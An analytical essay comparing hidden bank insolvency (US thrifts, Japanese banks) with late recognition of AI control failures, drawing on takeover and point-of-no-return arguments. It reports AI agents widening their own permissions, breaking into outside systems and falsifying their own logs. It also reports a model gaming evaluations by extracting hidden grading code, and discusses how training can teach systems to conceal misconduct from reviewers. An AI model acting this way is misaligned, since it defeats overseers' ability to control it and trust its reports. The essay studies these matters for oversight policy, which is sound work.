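# Concealed bank insolvency as a model for late recognition of AI control failures, and where the model breaks down

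## What the comparison says

A bank is insolvent when its assets would sell for less than it owes. An insolvent bank can keep taking deposits and making loans for years if depositors leave their money there and the official with the power to close it prefers to wait. Hundreds of American savings and loan associations did so in the 1980s, as did Japanese banks with large unrecognised losses in the 1990s.

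The comparison applies that delay to artificial intelligence. A company could lose some or much of its control over one of its AI systems, and both the company and its regulator might fail to admit it until nobody could fix it. Whether banking is a good guide to such a case depends on what a bank's accounts record and what happens when a bank cannot pay. A single balance sheet is enough to explain the first.

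### One thrift, valued twice

A savings and loan association, or thrift, is a US lender that funds long-term home loans with short-term deposits. A thrift might hold $100m of new 30-year mortgages at a fixed 7% and owe its depositors $95m. Its borrowers would pay about $8.06m in a single payment each year. The $5m difference between the thrift's assets and debts is its net worth, which belongs to the owners and absorbs losses.

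Now suppose that market rates rise to 13%. The borrowers notice nothing and go on paying $8.06m. But an investor can now earn 13% on a new loan, and will buy these old ones only at a price that gives the same return. That price is the value today of thirty payments of $8.06m, discounted at 13%:

8.06 × (1 − 1.13⁻³⁰) / 0.13 ≈ $60.4m

The deposits have not shrunk to match.

| | On the books | At market value |
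|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $100m | $60.4m |
| Deposits owed | $95m | $95m |
| Net worth | +$5m | −$34.6m |

Book value is the value at which accounting rules record an asset. For a mortgage that the lender meant to keep, the rules of the time based it on the sum lent, so the middle column does not change when interest rates do. The right-hand column shows market-value insolvency, which means the thrift could not pay its depositors even by selling everything it has.

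The cushion is gone well before rates reach 13%. A rise of half a percentage point, to about 7.5%, is enough to cut the value of the mortgages to $95m, even though every borrower is still paying on time.

The loss eventually reaches the books through income. Brumbaugh and Carron (1987), in *Thrift Industry Crisis*, put the average cost of thrifts' funds at 7% in 1978 and more than 11% in 1982. At 11%, the imaginary thrift owes $10.45m a year in interest and earns $7m. It loses $3.45m a year before wages and rent, enough to use up its book net worth in about seventeen months.

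Cash lasts even longer. Roger Mehle, once an assistant secretary of the US Treasury, argued that thrifts had no serious problem because they received mortgage payments in cash, while most of the interest they owed was only credited to savings accounts and not withdrawn. He was right about the cash but left out that the credited interest is itself a debt. After one year at 11%, the thrift owes its depositors about $105m.

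Still, there was a reasonable case for waiting. If rates returned to 7%, the mortgages would be worth close to $100m again and the shortfall would disappear without anyone acting. Money-market rates did fall, from over 16% to below 9% by 1983. But *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson, 1993) points out that the lender bears the full loss when rates rise and misses much of the gain when they fall, because American borrowers can repay early and refinance when rates fall far enough.

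The whole industry looked like the imaginary thrift. For 1982, Brumbaugh and Carron give its net worth as 3.69% of assets under the supervisor's own accounting rules, 2.95% under the rules for ordinary public companies, 0.54% after subtracting intangible assets, and −12.03% at estimated market value. The supervisor used the first measure to decide which thrifts needed attention, and generally closed a thrift only when its net worth by that measure reached zero. At the end of 1982, 80 thrifts were insolvent by the supervisor's rules and 201 by ordinary accounting. Without intangible assets, the count was 415, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the federal deposit insurer.

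The main intangible asset was goodwill, and it shows how far book value could differ from what a buyer would pay. Suppose a healthy thrift takes over the imaginary thrift for nothing. It acquires loans worth $60.4m and deposits of $95m, and records the $34.6m difference as goodwill. From July 1982 the supervisor let thrifts write goodwill off over up to 40 years. The $39.6m discount on the loans is counted as the buyer's income over their expected life, usually about ten years. In equal yearly instalments, that is $3.96m of income against $0.87m of expense, so buying an insolvent lender adds roughly $3.1m a year to the buyer's reported profit.

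### What happened in the United States and Japan

In 1980 the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), a federal fund, insured deposits at 3,993 thrifts with $604bn in assets. By the end of 1982 the 415 insolvent thrifts held $220bn. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25bn, but the FSLIC had only $6.3bn. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised the thrifts and ran the FSLIC, chose forbearance, meaning that it neither enforced capital rules against thrifts that failed to meet them nor closed those thrifts. It had already cut the minimum net worth from 5% of insured accounts to 4% in November 1980 and to 3% in January 1982. Thrift assets then grew by 56% in three years, much of it in commercial property loans, and when property prices fell these loans produced a second wave of losses. Economists called the insolvent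 survivors zombies because only a government guarantee and forbearance kept them going. Federal auditors declared the FSLIC itself insolvent at the end of 1986. Congress authorised $10.8bn of borrowing in 1987 and in August 1989 passed a law that abolished the fund and paid for closures. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation puts the final cost at about $160bn, of which taxpayers paid $132bn. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025) estimates in *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle* that the total was roughly 5% of a year's GDP.

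Japan's losses began when its property and share bubbles collapsed at the start of the 1990s. The damage spread slowly, and *Overcoming the Global Financial Crisis* (Kang and Syed, 2009) notes that early signs of recovery raised hopes. The regulator's first policy was again forbearance, as the Bank of England's *Dealing with a banking crisis* recounts. This fitted an older "convoy" style of supervision, which in effect kept the weakest bank viable. Weak banks in turn propped up weak borrowers, the "zombie firms". The crisis became systemic in November 1997. On the morning of the 26th, after the finance minister had reported the failure of Tokuyo City Bank, the Bank of Japan telephoned the ministry to say that people were queuing outside banks, according to *Lessons of the 1997 Financial Crisis in Japan*. Banks then received public capital and faced stricter rules on disclosing bad loans,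 but *Will the U.S. Bank Recapitalization Succeed?* (Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) judges that these measures only partly succeeded until the economy began to recover in 2003.

### Four dates in the life of a failure

The AI equivalent of the hidden loss is a control failure, in which an AI system acts against its developer's limits in a way the developer has not stopped, whether or not anyone has noticed. Suppose a company sets an AI system to maintain its software and forbids it to change its own access permissions, but the system widens them anyway and keeps using the extra access. That is a control failure from the first day, even if the system's work is excellent. The definition deliberately includes trivial breaches as well as disastrous ones.

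Four dates matter in both an AI control failure and a bank insolvency. Occurrence is when the loss or failure happens. Detection is when someone first sees evidence of it. Recognition is when those with the power to act treat the evidence as a loss or failure and act on it. Forced settlement is when an event, such as a payment that a bank cannot meet, makes recognition unavoidable.

Years can separate any of these from the next. A construction loan described in the FDIC's history shows how the first gap opens. A developer wants to borrow $1m for two years at 12% interest, with a $40,000 fee. The thrift lends $1.28m, which also covers the fee and both years' interest, and pays itself those amounts out of the loan. If nobody will ever want the building, the loss exists from the day of the loan, but the developer cannot miss an interest payment for two years because the thrift is making the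 payments. Meanwhile, the thrift records a healthy income. A thrift that grew fast enough could cover the first bad loans with the fees on new ones.

For the interest-rate losses of 1980 to 1982, the long gap was between detection and recognition. Anybody with a table of interest rates could estimate the losses, and by November 1981 Mehle was arguing in the press that they did not matter. Thomson cites the economist Edward Kane's estimate that the cost of cleaning up the FSLIC's losses had reached $100bn as early as 1982, and a former chairman of the Bank Board endorsed that figure in testimony to Congress in 1990. (The commission's figure is a quarter of that, $25bn, and assumes that the insolvent thrifts' debts exceeded their tangible assets by a tenth.) Thomson dates the start of official recognition to 1987, and officials did not recognise that the fund was beyond saving until August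 1989. Recognition therefore began at least five years after detection, largely for political and budgetary reasons.

Forced settlement came slowly in the United States because insured depositors had little reason to run. The insurer, the FSLIC, ran short instead, and its reserves fell from −$6.3bn at the end of 1986 to −$75bn two years later. In Japan, the queues of November 1997 formed before the authorities had fully recognised the losses, and they hastened that recognition. The last two dates, recognition and forced settlement, can therefore coincide or occur in reverse order. Where a forced settlement occurs, it is best thought of as a deadline for recognition.

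On the same dates, the software system widens its permissions in March, and in June an engineer sees an odd log entry and files it as a bug. Recognition comes only when someone who could withdraw the system accepts that it has broken its limits, and withdraws or restrains it. It is much harder to say what would force that person to act if they preferred to keep treating the matter as a bug.

### When it is too late to act

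Late recognition is still useful if there is time to act on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that the time may run out long before anything visible happens. He was writing about how people choose careers in the field. They ask when AI systems might take over, and picture machines in firm political control of the world. He thinks they should plan around the point of no return, after which people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it substantially. That point could come years before AI systems have political control.

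Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe. Rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to. The conquest might take years more, but the outcome is already settled. In the second, many weak and narrow systems have spread through the economy. They are improving faster than the methods for keeping them safe, and they earn so much money that slowing down is politically impossible. In the third, AI is still poor at most things but very good at persuasion, and it has made public debate so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the danger seriously. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point about threats to humanity's survival in general and uses climate change as an example of a harm that arrives long after the last chance to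 prevent it.

None of the three examples needs an AI control failure in the sense defined above. The confined system has broken no limit, and a developer with flawless records of its behaviour would find no failure in them. The point of no return is therefore a fifth date, and its place among the other four can vary. The bank comparison already fits loosely here, because the thrift supervisors failed to act on losses that existed, whereas in Kokotajlo's first example the chance to act disappears before any loss occurs.

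One objection to the whole idea is that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. For the owners of the imaginary thrift, with $5m between them and insolvency, it was too late once market rates passed 7.5%. For the FSLIC, with $6.3bn against a bill of $25bn or more, it was too late by the end of 1982. For Congress, which could raise taxes, it was not too late in 1989. The losses are the same in each case, but the date depends on who is acting and with what resources. On this view, the point of no return is not a fact about the world in the way that the date of a bank's closure is. People also tend to lose influence over events gradually, through many decisions, so there may be no single day on which they lost it.

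Kokotajlo partly answers this. His definition refers to a particular "we", the people now trying to reduce the risk, and he allows that their influence might fade over several years or might have begun to fade years ago. But he mentions this only at the end, and his argument centers on a date.

The objection seems correct, but most of the warning still holds. A regulator with a given staff and legal powers does face a last moment at which it can make a difference, even if that moment is not sharply defined and a stronger regulator would have longer. But anyone who says it will be too late by a certain date should specify who would be acting and with what tools. A regulator can also delay that date by acquiring the power to shut a system down before it needs that power.

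The parts of the comparison match as follows, with one gap on the AI side.

| In a thrift | In the AI case |
|---|---|
| The asset: mortgages, which can lose value while the borrowers go on paying | The AI system, which can break its developer's limits while it goes on working |
| The ledger: book values of loans and deposits | Monitoring records: logs of the system's actions and the results of tests |
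| The supervisor, with the power to close the thrift | The regulator, or the developer itself, with the power to withdraw the system |
| A run, in which depositors all withdraw at once, or some other payment that the thrift or its insurer cannot meet | An open question |

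## Three views of whether the comparison holds

There is no agreed counterpart to a bank run in AI, and people's views of the comparison depend largely on how they interpret that gap. Some think the thrift story applies to AI mostly unchanged. Others think it is too reassuring, because a bank's losses eventually show and an AI control failure may not. A third group thinks it is too gloomy, because AI developers have better reasons to face their failures than thrift owners had.

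Nobody seems to have argued any of these positions in full with banks as the example, so the arguments below combine parts from different authors. Some compare finance with AI but do not discuss hidden insolvency, while others describe unacknowledged AI failures but do not mention banks. An author who supplies a premise here does not necessarily accept the conclusion.

### The comparison carries over

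1. A loss can exist for months or years before anyone with the power to act on it admits it. This was true of the thrifts' mortgages and can be true of an AI control failure.
2. Admitting the loss costs the responsible people something at once, while most of the benefit comes later and goes to others. (Those who find the comparison too gloomy deny this of AI developers.)
3. People in that position usually wait.
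4. The damage grows while they wait.
5. So unless something compels them, developers and regulators will recognise AI control failures too late, as supervisors did with insolvent thrifts.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The best support for that premise comes from *Legislating for the Future*, in which two law professors, Gould and Van Loo (2025), use financial crises to study how the US Congress deals with harms that have not happened yet. They include harms from climate change, biotechnology and AI in this group. A rule to prevent a future crisis costs a few large firms money now, and because they are few, they can easily organise against it. The benefit goes to the whole public in small shares, perhaps decades later. Legislators also cannot show voters the crisis that a rule prevented.

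Even a rule that passes may not last. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faces stricter federal oversight from $50bn to $250bn in assets. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank were major backers of the change, and both failed in 2023. Gould and Van Loo concede that it is hard to tie the lobbying directly to the vote.

Gould and Van Loo, however, are writing about legislatures that decline to guard against a possible crisis, whereas the Bank Board in 1982 already knew that hundreds of thrifts were insolvent and left them open. They list four things that legislators cannot know about a future harm: how likely it is, how bad it would be, whether a given rule would help, and whether the rule would create a new risk elsewhere. The Bank Board knew the first and had a fair estimate of the second. The same lopsided incentives may have been at work in both cases, but the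 Board had much less uncertainty to excuse its inaction. Gould and Van Loo call AI "at least partially analogous" to finance, which seems about right.

They also describe what lawmakers have done about officials who would rather wait. After the savings and loan scandals, Congress passed a law in 1991 that automatically subjects an undercapitalised bank to closer oversight and limits on its growth, whether or not its supervisor wants to act. Congress used a similar device on the Environmental Protection Agency, which kept missing deadlines for rules on waste, partly because industry sued it. If the agency missed one deadline, a tough rule would take effect, and if it missed the next, a tougher one would. Delay now hurt the firms that had been causing it, and the agency faced fewer lawsuits and met its deadlines. So the second premise describes incentives that a statute can reverse. But such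 a statute needs a measurable trigger, such as a bank's capital, and nobody has agreed on an equivalent for control over an AI system.

A supervisor can also recognize a problem, hold broad powers and still not use the strongest one. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Credit Suisse. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had expressed concerns about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. FINMA said afterwards that its powers needed strengthening, so the case does not clearly show whether it was unwilling or unable to do more. The case also ended in a forced settlement, which may have no equivalent in AI.

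Rosenbacke and colleagues use the case to criticise a plan by the AI developer Anthropic to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic cites bank supervision as a model for the plan, but a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for its pay. It can also escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can eventually freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator who can only look and publish has neither this independence nor these powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues would start by asking developers to publish who holds the power to stop a system. Later, a contract would let an outsider halt very large training runs, the release of very capable models, and the use of autonomous AI agents outside a closed test environment.

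They also want each developer to publish how long a system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They ask for these figures because they worry about "review debt", the questions about one generation of systems that a developer leaves unresolved when it starts on the next. Review debt is the closest thing in their paper to a hidden loss. It can accumulate before anyone has to deal with it, much as the interest that thrifts credited to savers' accounts accumulated before they had to pay it out.

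Their evidence from AI is weaker than their evidence from banking. They cite one measured delay, at OpenAI, where engineers saw signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents in May 2026 and understood its significance in July. This supports the first premise, since the failure preceded its recognition. It gives little support to the second and third, because the engineers seem to have misunderstood what they saw, and nothing in the account suggests that they preferred not to know. The two-month delay is also much shorter than the five years or more in the thrift case. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of the kind they recommend. The authors describe their historical examples as principles, not proof.

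In a bank stress test, a regulator imagines a severe recession and estimates whether a bank would still have enough capital at the end of it. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the law professor Kathryn Judge observes that regulators hesitate to run any public exercise that might reveal bad news unless they can limit the damage. She explains that the American tests of early 2009 were so rigorous because Congress had already given the Treasury $700bn, which it could put into any bank that failed the test and could not raise the money elsewhere. By contrast, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which insured deposits at savings and loans, had about a quarter of the money it needed in 1982.

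Judge's point about banks suggests why an AI regulator might be reluctant to look for failures. A government whose hospitals and payment systems could not run without a certain AI system would have little desire to learn that the system had broken its limits. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends preparing society to withstand the restriction or shutdown of critical infrastructure. That preparation would help an AI regulator in roughly the way the $700bn helped bank regulators, because officials who could switch a system off without serious disruption would be freer to investigate it.

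### The comparison is too reassuring

1. An outsider can put a figure on a bank's hidden loss.
2. The loss has a limit, because savers and investors cannot lose more than they put in.
3. Sooner or later the bank or its insurer cannot make a payment, and the concealment ends.
4. An AI control failure may have no measurable size, no limit, and no date on which anything falls due. (Those who find the comparison too gloomy deny this, and point to logs and victims.)
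5. So banking history makes late recognition look expensive but survivable, when in AI it may come after the point of no return.

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines how the fourth premise could come true. In his story, companies sell AI systems for customer service, and the systems sometimes give false information or insult people. The companies train them not to, incidents become rarer, and some people conclude that the market takes care of safety. Later systems do scientific research and try to make money in markets, and some fake data or steal. The companies train this out too, and the number of incidents falls again.

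Training penalises a system only for misconduct that people catch, so a system can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving only where nobody will notice. Suppose a system cheats on 100 of every 10,000 tasks and reviewers catch 50 of the cases. After more training, they catch five. The system may now cheat on ten tasks, with reviewers still catching half, or it may still cheat on 100 and conceal 95 of them. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who appeared unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation.

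A thrift's reported profits could also improve while its condition got worse, as happened under the goodwill rules. But the value of its mortgages did not depend on whether the thrift knew an examiner was checking.

The people in Karnofsky's story carry on for reasons a thrift supervisor would recognise. When a cautious employee asks for a pause, a colleague replies that a less careful company, or another country, would go ahead. Up to this point the story fits the view that the comparison carries over, but its ending does not. By the time people have noticed and diagnosed one incident, developers have greatly improved on the system behind it, AI has gained more influence over the economy, and calls for a halt come too late. No equivalent of the 1989 law follows, because people no longer have the power to pass one.

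Karnofsky presents the story as a way to visualise what might happen, not as an argument, and thinks its details are very unlikely to match the future. He says that the case for concern is not "anywhere near watertight" and that training by reward and penalty might just work.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the decisive moment may already have passed. *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* (Gardels, 2026) reports a podcast interview in which Russell describes two transitions. After the later one, people no longer have a say in what happens. The earlier one, which he says is much harder to perceive, comes when the time left before the loss of control is shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. If four years are left and the work will take six, the earlier transition has already happened, even if every AI system still obeys its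 limits. No set of accounts could record it, because both figures are forecasts. Most of the people Russell talks to believe that the earlier transition has happened.

This is close to Kokotajlo's point of no return, except that L depends on how fast developers move. If they slowed down enough to turn four years into eight, L would exceed S again. Russell doubts they can, because he thinks a chief executive who held back the next system until the control problem was solved would lose investors' confidence and then the job. Two heads of leading companies have said they want to stop, but only if everyone else does.

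The interview is weak evidence because Russell relies on the people he happens to talk to, not a survey. He also goes too far in saying that the companies are "not really even working on" the control problem. For example, Evan Hubinger, whom Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, has a job at Anthropic stress-testing alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. But Hubinger says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning AI systems far more capable than people.

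One chief executive told Russell that governments will not act before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive regards such a disaster as the best case, because without one a larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe would come later. So even a pessimist inside the industry expects some kind of forced settlement. But a bank's obligations fall due under contracts, whereas an AI disaster has no due date, and nothing ensures that the first one will be small enough to recover from or will come before the point of no return.

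Ordinary AI errors can already persist without interrupting a service. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) examines the rules for keeping financial services running, which rule-makers designed with outages in mind. An AI service can give wrong answers all day and still pass a check on whether it responds. This is a problem more of accuracy than of control, but it shows that a continuous service is poor evidence of a sound one, much as a thrift's steady cash flow was poor evidence of solvency.

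The argument is weakest at the word "may" in its fourth premise. AI control failures include trivial breaches, and most failures will be small and reparable. To set the banking record aside, one would need some idea of how many will be large or irreparable, but Karnofsky notes that estimates of the risk from AI systems with dangerous goals of their own range from about 1% to about 99%. Bank losses are not always easy to count either. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big American mortgage companies, comfortably passed their supervisor's stress tests, then needed $191bn of public money after house prices fell further than the worst case in the test.

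### The comparison is too gloomy

1. AI systems leave logs, and their failures hurt people and firms who complain. (Those who find the comparison too reassuring deny that this holds for the failures that matter most.)
2. Developers suffer from their own failures, because customers leave and because an unreliable system is of less use to its maker. (Those who think the comparison carries over deny that this outweighs the cost of admitting a failure.)
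3. Thrift owners felt much less of this pressure, because insured savers had little reason to leave an insolvent thrift.
4. Governments and companies can build up defences as problems appear, without having to prevent every failure.
5. So people will recognise and correct most AI control failures sooner than supervisors recognised the thrifts' losses.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor supply the fourth premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, both of which they count as "normal" even though they transformed the world. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They recommend resilience as the response to catastrophic risks, and warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

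In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. Thompson accepted their view of AI's economic effects but thought its dangers were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. They set out three marks of an extraordinary measure: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the case for it needs to be.

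Their main practical objection is that such measures are brittle. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they expect rivals to match the most advanced systems within months. A ban therefore relies on a single barrier that weakens over time, while resilience spreads defences across society.

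Slow adoption of AI does not guarantee time to adapt to misuse or control failures. Kapoor and Narayanan use slow adoption to explain why AI has not yet displaced many workers, but they do not rely on it in their case about misuse, since an attacker need not wait for anyone to reorganise an office. The reply hardly discusses control failures, but these need not wait for customers to adopt AI either. A company can lose control of a system that it uses only in its own laboratory.

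Resilience offers protection that does not depend on anyone admitting a failure. A hospital that can run on paper for a week is safer whether or not a developer discloses that its system has gone wrong. If enough such defences existed, late recognition would matter less, and the thrift story would be a much weaker warning.

But the thrifts also show how a defence can backfire. Deposit insurance was a resilience measure, and it protected savers so well that the losses could keep growing. A society that barely notices when an AI system fails may put less pressure on the developer to find out why. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, which they attribute partly to sclerosis in the federal government. Their fourth premise is about what institutions can do, and they do not claim that institutions are doing it.

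The premises about logs and about developers' own losses need other support. Stored records do let people find failures late, which supports the first premise. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. But Anthropic searched only after a disclosure by OpenAI, a competitor, and OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own logs.

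Rosenbacke and colleagues also make the best case that developers gain from facing their failures, although they are not optimists. They argue that a hospital can use an AI system in real decisions only as fast as it can defend those decisions afterwards, so a developer that can say who checked its system and who could have stopped it should sell more. They add that this happens only if buyers ask about this; otherwise the careful developer pays for the checks and gets nothing back.

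Unlike an insured saver at a thrift, a firm whose accounts an AI agent has just deleted will complain right away. But customers can punish a developer only for failures they notice. When a failure has no obvious victim, the same commercial pressure gives the developer a reason to keep quiet about it, so the argument for optimism is weakest for the failures that most resemble a hidden insolvency.

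In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens makes a different criticism. She thinks the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain why people read it, but it doesn't weaken the essay's argument.

The optimistic and pessimistic positions could both be right about different failures. Developers might catch the common, visible ones within days and miss a few serious ones. Their success with the common ones would encourage people to trust the records about the rest, as the falling incident count does in Karnofsky's story. The appropriate level of worry would depend on the proportion of failures that are caught and missed, which no one has measured.

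### Where they disagree

The three arguments come apart on six questions.

1. Does an AI developer keep anything like a bank's ledger, from which someone else could work out the size of a hidden failure?
2. Could share prices, insurance premiums or other market prices reveal a control failure that the developer has not admitted?
3. What would force a hidden control failure into the open, as a missed payment does for a bank?
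4. How fast does the damage grow while people wait, and at what stage does it become irreparable?
5. Do the officials who oversee AI have the reasons to look away that thrift supervisors had?
6. Would AI developers overlook their own failures, given what those failures cost them?

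## Whether AI has anything like a bank's ledger

The imaginary thrift's books gave it $5m of net worth when it was $34.6m short, but they also contained the facts needed to calculate the shortfall: each loan's size, interest rate and remaining term. An AI developer can record every command its systems run, which is far more detail than a thrift ever kept. It is less clear that someone outside the company could work out the size of a hidden failure from those records.

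### What a supervisor gets from a ledger

A ledger has four properties that help a supervisor.

- The entries share a unit. A house loan in Ohio and a savings account in Texas are both sums of dollars.
- They add up. Ten loans of $100,000 and one of $1m come to $2m, and the total means something.
- Someone outside the bank can confirm each of them. The borrower has a copy of the loan contract and the saver has a passbook.
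- The bottom line can be negative, and nobody had to choose where zero lies. Below it, the bank owes more than it owns.

A borrower can confirm that he owes $100,000 at 7% for another 20 years, but he doesn't know what an investor would pay for the loan. A ledger is therefore much more reliable about the terms of contracts than about their value, and both thrifts and their supervisors took advantage of this.

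The economist Edward Kane (1987), in *No Room for Weak Links in the Chain of Deposit Insurance Reform*, describes how lenders could hide losses without any change in the rules. Accountants generally carried assets at what they had cost, so a lender could report gains by selling assets that had risen in value and avoid reporting losses by keeping those that had fallen. Suppose a thrift has bought two blocks of bonds for $10m each, and one is now worth $12m and the other $7m. The thrift sells the first block, reports a $2m profit and leaves the second on its books at $10m. Its books now show $22m instead of $20m, although its assets are still worth $19m, as they were before the sale.

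According to *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab* (Kane and Yu, 1994), the supervisor, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, went further and authorised inflated goodwill in the mergers it arranged, along with cosmetic accounting entries. These rules made the accounts of both the thrifts and their insurer, the FSLIC, look healthier. Kane explains that a deposit insurer officially lost money only when it took a failed client's shortfall into its own accounts, so the FSLIC had no loss to report on an insolvent thrift while it left that thrift open.

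But the entries underneath the misleading totals survived. Every insured thrift had to file regular financial reports with the Bank Board. From March 1984 these reports gave the average interest rate on each type of asset and debt, and the time left before that rate could change. Kane and Yu used the reports for 1985 to 1989 to estimate what each thrift was worth. They sorted assets into eleven classes and debts into five, then subdivided each class by how long its rates were fixed. They projected the payments for each group and discounted them at market rates, which they took mainly from well-capitalised thrifts.

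One line of such a report might list $10m of mortgages at 7% with 15 years left. If similar loans now earn 10%, the calculation used earlier for the imaginary thrift values these mortgages at about $8.35m, assuming that nobody repays early. Kane and Yu assumed that 5% of loans well below the market rate would be repaid early each year. Repeating the calculation for every line and subtracting the thrift's debts gives its net worth. By this method, 1,073 thrifts were insolvent at the end of 1985, with a combined shortfall of $31.8bn. The shortfall peaked at $50.7bn at the end of 1988.

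The estimates are rough. Kane and Yu valued property with a price index that they thought understated the fall in prices, and they left some items at book value because they had no payments to project. The estimated cost of a clean-up depended even more on their assumptions. Settling everything in 1989 would have cost $119.6bn if disposing of a thrift cost 9% of its assets, and $162.7bn if it cost 15%. But anyone who prefers another percentage can recalculate the cost in dollars, and the insolvent thrifts remain insolvent whichever percentage is used.

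Kane and Yu's paper came out five years after the FSLIC closed, too late to help it, but Brumbaugh and Carron published their market-value estimate for 1982 while the fund was still operating. Other people could redo the calculation even though the supervisor controlled the official total.

### The records that an AI developer keeps

Four kinds of AI record might serve as a ledger: logs of what AI agents do, test transcripts, the reasoning that models write out as they work, and published risk ratings.

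An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Its log lists the commands it runs, the files it opens and the messages it sends. The natural unit to count is the action, but actions vary in importance. Deleting a temporary file and copying a password each count as one action, so the total shows only how active the agent was.

Outsiders may be able to confirm what an agent did if it acted on somebody else's computers. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI revealed that agents built on its models were responsible. Hugging Face had its own evidence, much as a borrower has a copy of the loan contract. But nobody outside the developer has a second record of what an agent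 does on the developer's own machines, and the agent may be able to change the only record. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the research organisation the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), mentions that some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts. A thrift's books could also be falsified, but by a crooked manager rather than by the mortgages recorded in them.

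Test transcripts come closer to a ledger because the tester decides how many trials to run. If a model breaks a rule in 5 of 100 trials, the rate is 5%, and another tester can repeat the experiment on the same model. This is an advantage over banking, where no examiner can make the same loan a thousand times to see how often it defaults. But adding a 5% rate on one test to a 1% rate on another doesn't give a meaningful total, because the tests differ in difficulty and stakes.

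The second tester also needs the developer's cooperation. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the resulting post. METR says both sides understood the approval as a check for confidential information and that it changed no conclusions. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. The thrifts had no such veto over how Kane and Yu used their reports.

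Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a developer can search this text for plans to break a rule. The text may also state the model's reason for an act, which no bank record does. METR credits OpenAI for not training its models against this text. If a developer penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it down. However, the model that the developer is trying to check is the only author of this record.

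Developers publish risk ratings in system cards, the documents that describe new models. OpenAI's scale has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, and METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach it. Bank examiners also used ratings, marking a weakening bank down in stages until it officially became a "problem institution". Kane reports that more than 20% of savings and loans had this status in 1987. But someone else could recheck the accounts behind a bank's rating, while the tests and logs behind an AI rating mostly stay inside the company.

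| Record | Unit | Do entries add up? | Who outside can confirm it? | Bottom line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank ledger | Money | Yes | Borrowers and depositors | Net worth, which can be negative |
| Agent logs | Actions of very unequal importance | Only as a count | The owner of any outside system the agent touches | None |
| Test transcripts | Rate of success or rule-breaking | Within one test | A tester to whom the developer gives access | None |
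| Written reasoning | Suspicious passages | Only as a count | Nobody | None |
| Risk ratings | Levels on a company's scale | No | A tester to whom the developer gives access | A threshold that the company chose |

A threshold such as "Critical" is the closest thing in the table to a bottom line. But it marks how dangerous a model's abilities are, and a model at any level of ability may or may not stay within its limits.

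The lack of a single total is a problem for legislators who want an automatic trigger like the one in the 1991 banking act, but not for engineers, who can read a log, find the fault and fix it. A trigger based on the number of log entries would make the busiest developer look like the most dangerous.

### One model with three scores

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, shows how much can depend on classification. A model with a horizon of 11 hours completes about half of the tasks that would take a person 11 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long the model can run.

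METR had trouble applying this to GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task does not allow. In one task, the model's interim submissions contained code designed to expose information about the hidden tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

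| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

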